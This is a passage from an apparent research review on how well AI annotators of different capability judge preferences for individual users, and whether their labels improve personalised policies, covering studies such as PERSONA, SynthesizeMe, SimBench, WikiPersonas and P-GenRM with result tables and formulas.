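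The weak annotator did much worse when it had to judge new kinds of response. In most of these experiments, the pairs existed before training began, and the annotator had learned from similar ones. Afzali and colleagues also had a 3B policy write new pairs throughout training, with Qwen2.5 0.5B labelling them. On the dialogue data, the trained policy beat its starting model on 55.1 per cent of prompts. When a public reward model labelled the pairs instead, it won on 85.3 per cent. On summaries, the figures were 46.2 per cent with the weak annotator and 66.9 per cent with the reward model, so the weak annotator's labels made the policy worse than its starting model.

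The better reward model also had half a billion parameters, so size can't explain the gap. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to the policy's new responses differing from those they had used to train their annotator. A larger annotator may still help when it has to label new responses, since Raychev and colleagues also had their annotators label new pairs throughout training and got the best stories with the largest one. A developer who wants to keep a small annotator would probably have to retrain it as the policy changes, which means collecting more labels from people or a stronger model.

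## How well can an AI annotator judge for one particular person?

Most labels discussed so far stood for what people in general prefer. Judging for one person is harder, and so is checking the result, because only that person knows which answer they prefer.

### First-person and third-person labels

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) distinguish a *first-person label*, which is the user's own choice, from a *third-person label*, which is someone else's guess at that choice based on a description of the user. They drew this distinction because researchers often ask outsiders to check personalised responses on a user's behalf.

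Suppose a retired nurse asks how to sleep better and can have either a list of tips or a longer explanation. Of 100 people who fit her description, 65 would prefer the list. A language model and a paid outsider each read the description and choose the list. If they do this for all 100 people, the model agrees with the outsider's choices (the third-person labels) 100 per cent of the time, but with the people's own preferences (the first-person labels) 65 per cent of the time.

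No annotator can do better than 65 per cent from that description alone. If $p$ is the share of people fitting a description who prefer the first of two responses, the best guess is whatever the majority prefers. Over many pairs, the highest possible agreement is therefore

$$a_{\max} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\, 1-p)\big]$$

A more capable annotator can get closer to this limit, but only more information can raise it. Suppose the developer also knows what each of the 100 people chose last time. Sixty chose a list, and 54 of them want a list again. Forty chose an explanation, and 29 of them want another one. Predicting that each person will repeat their earlier choice is right for 83 people instead of 65.

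*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) used only third-person labels. The researchers built 1,586 fictional Americans from census records and had GPT-4 add details such as lifestyle and personality. GPT-4 wrote a generic response to each question, then rewrote it to suit the persona. The researchers counted the rewritten version as the preferred one.

To test whether models could stand in for these fictional people, they asked 80 participants to imitate 20 of the personas and choose between responses to ten questions. They then compared the majority choice for each persona with the choices of GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mistral Large. GPT-4's kappa with the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which is high for a matter of taste. But they give only this range, and they are inconsistent about which model did best, praising GPT-4's agreement with people in one passage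 and placing Llama 3 and Mistral Large ahead of it in another. The comparison therefore can't show whether a more capable annotator agreed more with the participants.

Even a reliable ranking would have had limited value. GPT-4 had probably rewritten one response in each pair to suit the persona, so both people and models could score well by spotting the rewrite. There was also no real person whose preference their judgments could be checked against.

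As with FSPO's refined personas, consistent labels are not necessarily accurate. *Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2024) found that two 7B models labelled toxic posts differently for different personas, and that each persona had much the same effect across 30 repeats of the test. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) compared personas with real annotators, using the older Llama 2 13B. On one dataset of abusive conversations, six of the eight personas matched none of the people who had labelled it.

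### Guessing from a short profile

Dong and colleagues did have answers from the people themselves. They gave four models a profile of each person, with facts such as age, education and religion, and asked the models to pick that person's answer from two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In PRISM, the answer was the chatbot response the participant had rated higher. In a US opinion survey, it was the participant's reply to a question. The other two tasks asked which of two texts the person had written.

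| Task | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | Command R+ | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot response preferred (PRISM) | 65.6% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 72.8% |
| Survey answer given | 56.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% | 63.5% |
| Essay written about a news story | 52.9% | 50.7% | 54.1% | 59.1% |
| Reddit comment written | 79.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 94.6% |

The Reddit task was easy because the comments often revealed facts in the profile. On the two tasks about people's choices, GPT-3.5 was clearly the weakest, but the other three models scored within two points of one another. These models are now old, but the similar scores of the top three suggest that the profiles were limiting them.

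The profiles also contributed little to the PRISM result. Without one, accuracy was still 68.5 per cent, presumably because one response was often better in general. (The paper attributes this comparison to Command R+, but the scores with a profile match its main results for GPT-4.) On the survey, where neither answer is better in general, accuracy was 57.5 per cent without a profile. GPT-4 scored about 58 per cent with one fact about the person, 61 per cent with three and 63.5 per cent with all ten.

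Dong and colleagues call this problem *persona sparsity*. For example, an annotator can infer very little about what somebody likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor.

People who saw the same profiles were about as accurate as GPT-4. For 300 of the survey answers, three paid annotators each guessed what the person had said. Their majority vote was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 62.3 per cent for GPT-4, and individual annotators averaged 59.6 per cent. This makes missing information a more likely explanation for the errors than a flaw specific to language models. It doesn't prove that 63 per cent was the limit, since people and models may overlook the same clues.

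The researchers also had each model rate its certainty from 1 to 100, depending on how strongly the profile supported its choice. When GPT-4 rated its certainty above their threshold of 80, it was right on 90.8 per cent of PRISM pairs and 80.4 per cent of survey answers. On the rest, it was right 70.3 and 60.2 per cent of the time, respectively. Its certainty also depended on the profile. When the profile contained only the person's education, GPT-4 was never highly certain about a PRISM pair.

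Weaker models were much worse at recognising when a profile contained too little information. GPT-3.5 was highly certain about 97 per cent of the survey answers and right on only 57 per cent of those. So a more capable annotator may be better at detecting that it lacks information, even when it can't compensate for the lack. But few labels remain if only the high-certainty ones are kept. GPT-4 was highly certain about only 12 per cent of PRISM pairs, 16 per cent of survey answers and four of 506 pairs of essays.

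### Deciding which facts about a user matter

A longer profile helps only if the annotator can tell which parts of it matter for the request. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested current models on three steps of personalisation: extracting facts about a user from old conversations, choosing the facts that matter for a new request, and judging the response that uses them. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The same three paid annotators, rather than the users, supplied the human labels for every step, so the study measures how well models agree with outsiders.

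Errors began with the profile. Llama 3.3 70B extracted facts from the chats of 47 real users and from three synthetic datasets, and the annotators judged whether each fact made sense. They found problems with an additional 22 per cent of the facts from real conversations. More than half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as inferring that a user was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. In another case, the model took five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter and attributed it to the user. Even a capable annotator will judge for the wrong person if it relies on such a profile.

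Zhang and colleagues trained a small verifier to catch these errors, using the human labels and RoBERTa, a compact language model from 2019. They scored it with *F1*, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged facts that really are bad, and *recall* is the share of bad facts that the verifier flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

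The trained verifier scored 0.726, compared with 0.634 for the best of five much larger models prompted with a description of the common errors. In a small trial on 250 facts, the researchers sent the flagged ones back to the extracting model for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58 to more than 90 per cent.

In the second step, people and models judged nearly 4,000 combinations of a fact and a request, deciding whether the fact should affect the response. Average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.426 between two people, 0.597 between two models, and only 0.300 between a person and a model. People and models disagreed mainly because each person considered about 20 per cent of the facts relevant, while the models chose 40 to 60 per cent.

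This difference alone would keep agreement low. Suppose a model marks half the facts as relevant, including all of the 20 per cent that a person chose. The model and the person agree on 70 per cent of the facts and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so kappa is only 0.4. The models' high agreement with one another shows that they share a low threshold for relevance, but it doesn't show that the threshold is correct.

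The table gives the scores against the majority vote of the three annotators, on requests that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Annotator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.267 | 0.942 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.272 | 0.979 | 0.426 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.334 | 0.819 | 0.474 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.345 | 0.832 | 0.488 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.355 | 0.934 | 0.514 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.372 | 0.838 | 0.515 |
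| RoBERTa, trained on human labels | 0.608 | 0.605 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on human labels | 0.611 | 0.674 | 0.641 |

GPT-5.4 scored below two much smaller open models, and a trained 4B model beat all three. The figures imply that about 18 per cent of the test facts were relevant. An annotator that rejected every fact would therefore have been right about 82 per cent of the time, more often than any of the untrained models, without identifying a single relevant fact.

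Zhang and colleagues trained the 4B model with reinforcement learning. It reasoned through each case five times, and training favoured the attempts that matched the human majority. In one case, a user described as creative asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. Before training, the model judged the user's creativity relevant, reasoning that a creative person might like more examples. After training, it judged it irrelevant, reasoning that a basic definition should be the same for everyone.

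The 4B model learned how strict these three annotators were, which the larger models could not infer from the prompt. It learned nothing new about any user. Over-selection is therefore a different problem from a thin profile, and human labels can correct it more cheaply than a larger model can. However, the held-out test seems to have covered only five requests, so the size of the 4B model's lead over the larger models is uncertain. The users themselves might also have been more or less strict than the annotators.

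### Rewarding the mention of a fact

In the third step, five models each wrote responses using the facts that people had voted relevant. The annotators compared each personalised response with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning no preference. They rated 54.6 per cent of the personalised responses as no better than the generic ones. Responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged slightly above 3, while those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 averaged below it. The same five models then judged the responses:

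| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The three annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

All five models overrated personalisation. Zhang and colleagues say that the proprietary models judged better than the open ones, but Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest of the five, came out slightly ahead in their own figures. It also gave the most inflated scores. A model can rank responses fairly well and still score them all far too high, which would mislead a developer who wanted to know whether personalisation had helped at all.

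A correlation of 0.37 sounds poor, but the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. The average of three ratings is steadier than any single one, so a fourth annotator of the same kind would be expected to correlate with it at about

$$0.325 \times \sqrt{\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.325}} \approx 0.44$$

The best models were therefore not far behind another outsider. Training small reward models on the human ratings didn't help much either, and they reached only about 0.3. The annotators had little common standard of quality for a model to learn, unlike with relevance.

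The models rated generously partly because they rewarded visible personalisation. A response might open with "Given your interest in machine learning" and then give the same advice as the generic version. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to find responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, and compared their ratings with those of the rest. The mention made almost no difference to people's ratings (0.03 points). Several open models rated responses with a mention clearly higher. GPT-5.4's ratings showed a gap close to people's, at −0.07 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 overcorrected and rated such responses 0.39 points lower.

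Models that mentioned facts more often in their own responses also rewarded mentions more when judging, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned facts in only 5 per cent of its responses. The correlation is fragile because it is based on just five models, but it suggests that the bias reflects how a developer trained a particular model more than how capable the model is.

### Learning from a person's past choices

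A person's earlier choices are first-person evidence, and they can reveal preferences that no profile lists. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, turned such choices into a prompt:

1. The model guesses which response the user preferred in each earlier pair and explains why. The method discards the explanations that led to a wrong guess.
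2. It tries several sets of the remaining explanations and keeps the one that best predicts other choices by the same user.
3. The model writes a persona from these explanations.
4. With the persona in its prompt, it repeats the process to find the most informative examples.

The researchers tested each part separately on people from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They deliberately made the test hard by keeping only pairs on which five AI judges had disagreed strongly. These are the results for PRISM with three sizes of Llama 3, each with a margin of error of about 1.2 points:

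| Information about the user | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographic profile | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Selected past choices, with explanations | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |

With a demographic profile, the 70B model did no better than the 3B model, apparently because the profile held nothing more for a larger model to extract. Past choices did not help the 3B model but raised the 70B model's accuracy by more than three points.

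The prompt for the demographic profiles came from Dong and colleagues, whose 70B model scored 72.2 per cent on PRISM. The two studies selected their data differently in several ways, but the fall to 53.9 per cent is consistent with the earlier sign that general quality decided most of the easy pairs. The fall is also a reason not to compare these results directly with the 82.8 per cent that FSPO achieved on PRISM.

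On Chatbot Arena, the 70B model's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional past choice by the user, and five choices were enough for it to beat the same model without personal information. Using a newer model made less difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the complete method scored 57.8 per cent on PRISM, the same as Llama 70B with past choices alone.

The personas captured only a little about each user, and much of their content would have suited almost anybody. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from a chatbot, so Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini decide whether each persona matched its user's statement. For personas from the 70B model, it found a match 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 47 per cent when the researchers paired the persona with a random user.

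An ordinary reward model trained on data pooled across users beat all of these prompts. It scored between 61.7 and 64.3 per cent on PRISM, and adding the personas barely changed that. At least with these methods, knowing what this population tends to like helped more than having a handful of one person's choices.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected people's reasons as well as their choices. Its 32 trained annotators judged responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could answer that they had no preference. Afterwards, they watched replays of their own sessions and explained each decision aloud. The researchers gave a language model up to eight of a person's judgements and had it predict others by the same person.

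The best setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the person's reasons, raised accuracy from 48.2 to 58.1 per cent on harmlessness and from 50.0 to 55.8 per cent on helpfulness. Across all models and settings, reasons added 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness compared with the choices alone. Logs of what people had clicked on and for how long lowered accuracy. Examples from the right person worked better than examples from somebody else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the gain didn't come only from seeing more examples. The choice of model mattered little, but all four models were fairly strong, so this may not hold for much weaker ones.

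The evidence that the models learned people's individual tastes is weaker than these gains suggest. On the items where a person disagreed with the majority, about a fifth of the total, the models predicted that person's answer 36 to 37 per cent of the time. Picking one of the three options at random would be right a third of the time, though He and colleagues point out that predicting the consensus would always fail on these items. Overall, the method did no better than always predicting each person's most common answer.

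Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because people don't always repeat their own judgements. He and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge the same items twice, so nobody knows how close to 100 per cent a perfect annotator could have come.

### Predicting a group and predicting its members

A stronger model is more clearly useful when it has to predict a group's average opinion. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 321 first-year high-school students in Japan. The students had answered biology questions and rated AI-written feedback on their own answers for qualities such as ease of understanding, so these are first-person labels from the people the feedback was meant to help.

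The researchers first had six models rate the feedback without information about the students, then compared the models' average ratings for each type of feedback and each quality with the students' averages. The correlation was 0.638 for GPT-5 and 0.057 for Qwen3-VL 8B. A capable model can evidently predict to some extent what students like in general. Adding personality profiles had inconsistent effects, raising the correlation for Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.434 to 0.706 and lowering it for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.532 to 0.098.

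That advantage largely disappeared for individual ratings. Without examples of a student's earlier ratings, many models' predictions had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the actual ratings. Six examples improved every model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, reaching 0.479 when it also had a personality profile. The 8B model sometimes matched or beat larger ones. Some of the improvement from the examples may come from learning how generous each student is, because the correlation pools all the students. A model that predicts 3 for a student who usually gives 3, and 1 for a student who usually gives 1, will do well on this measure even if it can't predict which feedback either of them prefers.

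Greater capability also didn't remove a shared bias towards detail. Of GPT-5's average ratings for individual pieces of feedback, 65 differed from the students' by at least a point, and all 65 were too high. Almost half of these were for feedback designed to cover everything needed to reach the answer. The 8B model had only 21 such disagreements, probably because it tended to give middling ratings. As with the low bar for relevance, examples of what these students valued may have helped the larger model more than greater ability would have.

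Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested group prediction much more widely, with 45 models and 20 datasets that ranged from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. The models predicted what share of a group would choose each answer. In simplified form, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P, U)}\right)$$

where $P$ is the group's real distribution of answers, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ an even split. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If a group splits 70–30 and the model predicts 62–38, its distance is 0.08. An even split is 0.20 away, so the model scores 60.

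The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, though newer models may do better. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, while extra reasoning before answering made little difference. Models did worse when asked about a specific group instead of the whole population. The drop was small for groups defined by gender or age and largest for those defined by religious practice, at almost ten points. Hu and colleagues had chosen questions on which groups differed strongly, so the usual drop is probably smaller.

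The training that turns a base model into an assistant improved predictions by up to 40 points where people agreed, but the benefit shrank as they disagreed more. On a question with two answers, it would disappear at a split of around 76–24. The training made predictions worse on more evenly split questions, where an annotator most needs to know whom it is judging for.

Knowing the group better can even make an annotator worse for some of its members. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who fit a profile prefer response A, and an annotator picks A with probability $c$. Its average agreement with these people is

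$$0.7c + 0.3(1-c)$$

but its agreement with those who prefer B is only $1-c$. A weaker annotator that picks A 80 per cent of the time agrees with people 62 per cent of the time on average and with the minority 20 per cent of the time. A stronger one that always recognises the popular choice reaches 70 per cent on average, the most this profile allows, and never agrees with the minority. To do better for them, it needs evidence that separates them from the other 70 per cent, such as their own past choices. Being capable then helps again, because the annotator has to work out what that evidence means.

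## Does a more capable annotator produce better personalised models?

More capable annotators often agree with people more, but training on their labels doesn't necessarily make a policy more personalised. Suppose a user judges 100 pairs of responses. On 80 of them, everybody prefers the same response. On the other 20, the choice depends on personal taste. An annotator that gets the 80 right and guesses at random on the 20 will match the user on about 90 pairs, but a policy trained on its labels will learn only what everybody likes and nothing specific to this user.

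Call the 80 *shared pairs* and the 20 *user-specific pairs*. If $s$ is the share of shared pairs, and the annotator matches the user on a fraction $a_s$ of those and $a_u$ of the others, its overall agreement is

$$a = s\,a_s + (1-s)\,a_u$$

A second annotator might match the user on 85 per cent of the shared pairs and 80 per cent of the user-specific ones. Its overall agreement would be only $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 84$ per cent, but a policy trained on its labels could learn something about the user.

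Even agreement on user-specific pairs can mislead, since an annotator that always picks the more popular response matches most users while giving everyone the same label. For a choice between responses A and B, a better measure is how much the label changes with the user:

$$d = P(\text{label A} \mid \text{user prefers A}) - P(\text{label A} \mid \text{user prefers B})$$

This is 0 for an annotator that always picks A and for one that tosses a coin. It is 0.6 for an annotator that is right 80 per cent of the time for each group, and 1 for a perfect one.

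Suppose a reward model sees a description of the user along with the pair. If the annotator picks A with probability $q$, the best-fitting value of A's score minus B's is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For the annotator with $d = 0.6$, this gap is 1.39 for users who prefer A and −1.39 for users who prefer B. When $d = 0$, $q$ is the same for both groups, so the description doesn't help the reward model predict the annotator's choice, and better labels on the shared pairs don't change this.

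A more capable annotator therefore helps personalisation only as far as it raises $d$. It may still produce a better policy, because more accurate labels on shared pairs improve the responses for everyone. A developer can't tell from a higher win rate alone which kind of improvement has occurred.

### Labels for fifty famous people

Much of what an annotator needs to know about famous people is public. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 label preferences for 50 of them. GPT-4 had also chosen the people, so that they would differ in 11 respects, such as politics, diet and religion.

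It then wrote two kinds of question. *Personal* questions were ones a particular person might ask, such as a request from Joe Biden for a summary of a UN climate report. *Divergent* questions were the same for everyone in a group. For example, five people with different diets all asked for healthier versions of famous cuisines.

Zephyr-7B, a small open model, generated 50 responses to each question from different angles. Tang and colleagues kept four that differed in content but had similar scores from a general reward model, so that the choice between them would rarely depend on general quality. GPT-4 was given the person's name and picked a favourite through three knockout comparisons. For the actor Halle Berry, who is known for her ketogenic diet, it chose a list of keto-friendly dishes over a list of vegan ones. Each person ended up with 100 training pairs and 100 test pairs, half of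 each kind.

Human checkers agreed with 78 per cent of GPT-4's labels. The check covered only five of the 50 people, with ten questions and two checkers for each. Agreement ranged from 70 per cent for Joe Biden and Ellen DeGeneres to 95 per cent for Donald Trump. The average kappa was 0.51 between a checker and GPT-4 and 0.49 between two checkers, so GPT-4 agreed with the checkers about as much as they agreed with each other.

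The checkers were friends of the researchers, and neither they nor GPT-4 had asked the famous people anything, so both could make the same mistake. For example, GPT-4 listed DeGeneres as a vegan although she had given up the diet, and a question that checkers had to answer before starting also described her as vegan.

### A better description of the user

Tang and colleagues didn't try a weaker annotator for the labels, but they did compare models at inferring who the user was. Zephyr and GPT-4 each wrote a description of the person from a few earlier questions and preferred responses, without the name. GPT-4 also wrote a reference description with the name. The researchers then measured how many words each inferred description shared with the reference for the right person and with the reference for a random one:

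| Writer of the description | Information | Overlap with the right person | Overlap with a random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Earlier choices | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | Earlier choices | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | Name | 1.00 (the reference itself) | 0.33 |

GPT-4 shares more words with a reference that it wrote itself, but this affects both columns, so the difference between the columns is a fairer measure. That difference was 0.03 for GPT-4 and 0.01 for Zephyr. Neither model had learned much. For the actor Ian McKellen, Zephyr's description was almost entirely irrelevant. GPT-4 inferred that he was elderly but missed his LGBT activism, probably because none of the examples touched on it.

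The researchers then trained a single policy on many people's labels, with a description in front of each question, and tested it on people not in the training data. They counted how often the policy gave a higher probability to the response that GPT-4 had labelled as preferred. Descriptions from GPT-4 worked better than those from Zephyr, which worked better than the raw examples. The reference descriptions and the bare names worked best. GPT-4's descriptions also spread the improvement more evenly across people than Zephyr's.

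Replacing Zephyr with GPT-4 adds capability, since both models inferred what the user was like from earlier choices, while giving GPT-4 the user's name adds information. Both changes helped, but only the first is possible for an ordinary user, because GPT-4's training data contains nothing about them. The second comparison is also a little circular, because the model that wrote the reference descriptions had used the same knowledge to label the test pairs.

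A policy without any description improved mainly on the personal questions and hardly at all on the divergent ones. A policy trained on one person's labels also got better at predicting other people's labels on the personal questions, but not on the divergent ones. Many of the "personal" pairs therefore seem to have been shared pairs in the sense used here, because a question can be specific to one person and still have an answer most people would prefer. A test with only such questions could give a high score to a policy that had no information about its users.

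Results were similar for written responses. GPT-4 judged the responses to two questions per person, one of each kind. With GPT-4's description, the trained policy beat untrained Zephyr 64 per cent of the time and beat itself without a description 68 per cent of the time. Adding the same description to untrained Zephyr made its responses slightly worse, so the policy apparently had to learn to use it. Each figure comes from about 100 comparisons and could be off by nearly ten points. Tang and colleagues did not run this test with Zephyr's descriptions, so it doesn't show how much the policy's responses benefited from a stronger model's descriptions.

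### Stronger judges of real users' choices

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models predicted real people's choices with and without information about those people. It used the hard test that Ryan and colleagues assembled, which covers 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 PRISM participants. When given user information, the model read three of the person's earlier choices and any stated wishes. It then wrote a persona and a weighted list of criteria for the current request, and scored both responses against the list.

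| Model | Arena, no user information | Arena, with it | PRISM, no user information | PRISM, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4% | 62.2% | 52.0% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.0% | 65.6% | 54.0% | 61.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 64.5% | 69.1% | 56.3% | 63.9% |

The most capable model, o3, was the most accurate in every column. Most of its lead was already there when it was given no information about the user beyond the request. On Arena, it led the 8B model by 8.1 points without user information and 6.9 points with it. On PRISM, the lead grew from 4.3 to 5.5 points with user information. The 70B model's lead over the 8B model grew on both datasets, but none of these changes is large compared with the margins of error. The results show that stronger models judge these pairs better, but there is only weak evidence that they make better use of information about the user.

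A small model could overtake o3 with the right training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues first trained the 8B model to imitate personas and criteria written by o3. It then scored 66.8 per cent on Arena and 57.1 per cent on PRISM, well below o3. Next they used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for picking the response the user had chosen, followed by a final stage with more difficult pairs. These two steps raised the scores to 72.7 and 65.3 per cent. With the same training, the 70B model scored less than a point higher on each dataset.

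More evidence about each user made a bigger difference than a larger model. On Arena, the 8B version scored 59.8 per cent with one earlier choice per user, 64.6 per cent with two and 72.7 per cent with three, but a fourth did not improve the score.

When the model judged by the criteria of eight similar users instead of the user's own, its accuracy fell to 66.9 per cent on Arena and 57.7 per cent on PRISM. An annotator that had learned only general preferences would have lost much less accuracy, so the drop is fairly good evidence that some of the model's labels reflected the individual user's preferences.

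### From better labels to better policies

The next step is to train the same personalised policy on labels from annotators of different ability, keeping the personas, pairs and evaluator fixed. No published study seems to have done this. Lee and colleagues, and Tao and Li, changed the annotator while keeping the policy's size fixed, but their labels represented the preferences of people in general.

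Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained policies only on labels from their own 8B model. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than users, then rated how well each policy's responses suited the user, on a scale from 1 to 5. A Llama 3.1 8B policy rose from 2.95 to 3.32 with DPO and 3.35 with reinforcement learning, while Llama 3.1 70B without this training scored 3.16. The training clearly worked by this measure. But they trained no policy on o3's labels, or on labels from an annotator that ignored the user, so we can't tell how much the annotator's skill contributed.

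More accurate labels may also improve personalisation less than expected. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied reward models that guide a policy's output during generation, which avoids training a policy for each user. They found that accuracy at ranking a user's preferences was a very poor way to choose among these reward models. A reward model can rank two finished responses correctly and still give bad guidance on a half-written one. Training on preference pairs works differently, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the accuracies in the table above predict how well a model will be personalised.

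*APM* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much personalisation could improve with better labels and the same policy. Its method labels each user with the style principle they care about most and the direction of their preference, then uses the label to choose how to respond. With a 27B Qwen model, the method won 1.79 comparisons for every one it lost. Choosing correctly for every user would have raised the ratio to 2.88. Excluding ties, the win rate would have risen from 64 to 74 per cent.

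Poor labels also reduced the stronger policy's improvement more. When the researchers stopped deriving the labels from the contrast between two opposite responses, the study's other measure of improvement fell from 1.11 to 0.49 with the 27B model and from 0.65 to 0.25 with an 8B model. Results from small policies may therefore understate the benefit of a good annotator. However, the study varied how the labels were derived rather than the annotator's capability.

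### Inferring a user from a preference

Human preference data usually records which response people chose, but not what kind of person would prefer it. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave language models a question and two responses, and had them describe a person who would prefer the first. The researchers then swapped the responses so that the models described someone who would prefer the one most people had rejected. If someone asks about taking brownies to a cake sale, for example, most people might like a simple answer, but a practical person might also want advice on packaging.

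They tested nine models, including three sizes of Llama 3.1. GPT-4o predicted which response each persona would prefer, and a persona counted as accurate if the prediction matched the intended response. Personas from the 405B Llama were accurate 91 per cent of the time, and accuracy was only about six points lower for rejected responses than for preferred ones. Three doctoral students also found the personas for rejected responses plausible, though they expected these personas to fit fewer people. So even when one response in a pair is the clear winner, some users can still prefer the other.

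For training, Balepur and colleagues used only the 405B model's personas. They added one to each preference pair and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs with DPO, then compared it with a policy trained on the same pairs without personas. Both policies received a persona at test time. With Prometheus, a language model built for evaluation, as the judge of personalisation, the persona-trained policy won 63 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner.

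On everyday dialogue, this figure was 55 per cent for common personas and 71 per cent for uncommon ones. Ordinary training may already serve common tastes, which leaves more room to improve for people with uncommon ones. But on memory aids for vocabulary, the figure was higher for common personas (62 per cent, against 55 per cent for uncommon ones). Prometheus's judgements of personalisation are also rough, since they matched those of two of the researchers only 62 per cent of the time, with ties allowed.

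All the training personas preferred the winning response, so the policy could have ignored the persona on any single pair. It probably learned to use personas from differences across pairs. If someone who likes brevity appears with a short winner and someone who likes detail appears with a long one, the policy can connect the description to the style. This qualifies the calculation at the start, which treated each pair separately. The policy can learn user-specific preferences from many pairs that each have an undisputed winner, provided that the annotator describes the right person for each.

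Eight students then tested the policies on 144 personas they had written. On one set of questions, the students rated the persona-trained policy significantly more personalised and just as good at answering. On the other, the gain in personalisation was smaller and the answers were slightly worse. The test is valuable because each student rated responses to their own personas. The study would have answered the question about capability if the researchers had also trained policies on personas from the 8B and 70B models and had the students rate those.

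### Pairs on which two users disagree

A developer can also make the labels more personal by choosing pairs on which users' preferences differ. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (Wen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for fact-checking. Its policy, built on the 4B Qwen3.5, takes an explanation of why a claim is true or false and rewrites it to suit a particular reader.

For each claim, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote four versions of the explanation in different styles, such as a direct answer or one led by the evidence. A second model checked that the versions stuck to the facts. Qwen3.8-27B then chose on behalf of ten invented readers, whose profiles covered age, education, news habits and how much they liked to deliberate. It saw the versions in four different orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same at least three times.

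The researchers then looked for *reciprocal pairs*, on which two readers preferred opposite versions, and confirmed both preferences with the versions shown in both orders. Each pair appears twice in the training data with the labels reversed, so a policy that ignores the reader can't do better than chance on these pairs, however well it recognises good writing. The annotator's labels on them have a $d$ of 1 for its own simulated readers, though nobody knows the value for real people.

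With the same annotator and policy, the choice of pairs made a noticeable difference. The scores below are the share of rewrites that passed a fact check and beat the original explanation in both orders:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred versions | 77.3% |
| The same, then DPO with the original explanation as the loser | 74.5% |
| The same, then DPO on reciprocal pairs | 78.9% |
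| The same, then further training on the policy's own rewrites | 83.8% |

Ordinary pairs made the policy slightly worse, while reciprocal pairs made it slightly better. The 4.4-point difference is modest, and Qwen3.8-27B was both annotator and evaluator for these preferences. A generally better explanation will also beat the original, so the score can rise for reasons that have little to do with the reader.

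Another test in the study removes that problem. The policy wrote one explanation for the intended reader and another for a different reader of the same claim, and an evaluator compared them from the intended reader's point of view. Since the same policy wrote both, neither had an advantage in general skill. These are the shares of decided comparisons that the intended reader's version won:

| Evaluator | Against a random other reader's version | Against the most dissimilar reader's version |
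|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.7% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 65.6% | 75.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.9% | 86.9% |

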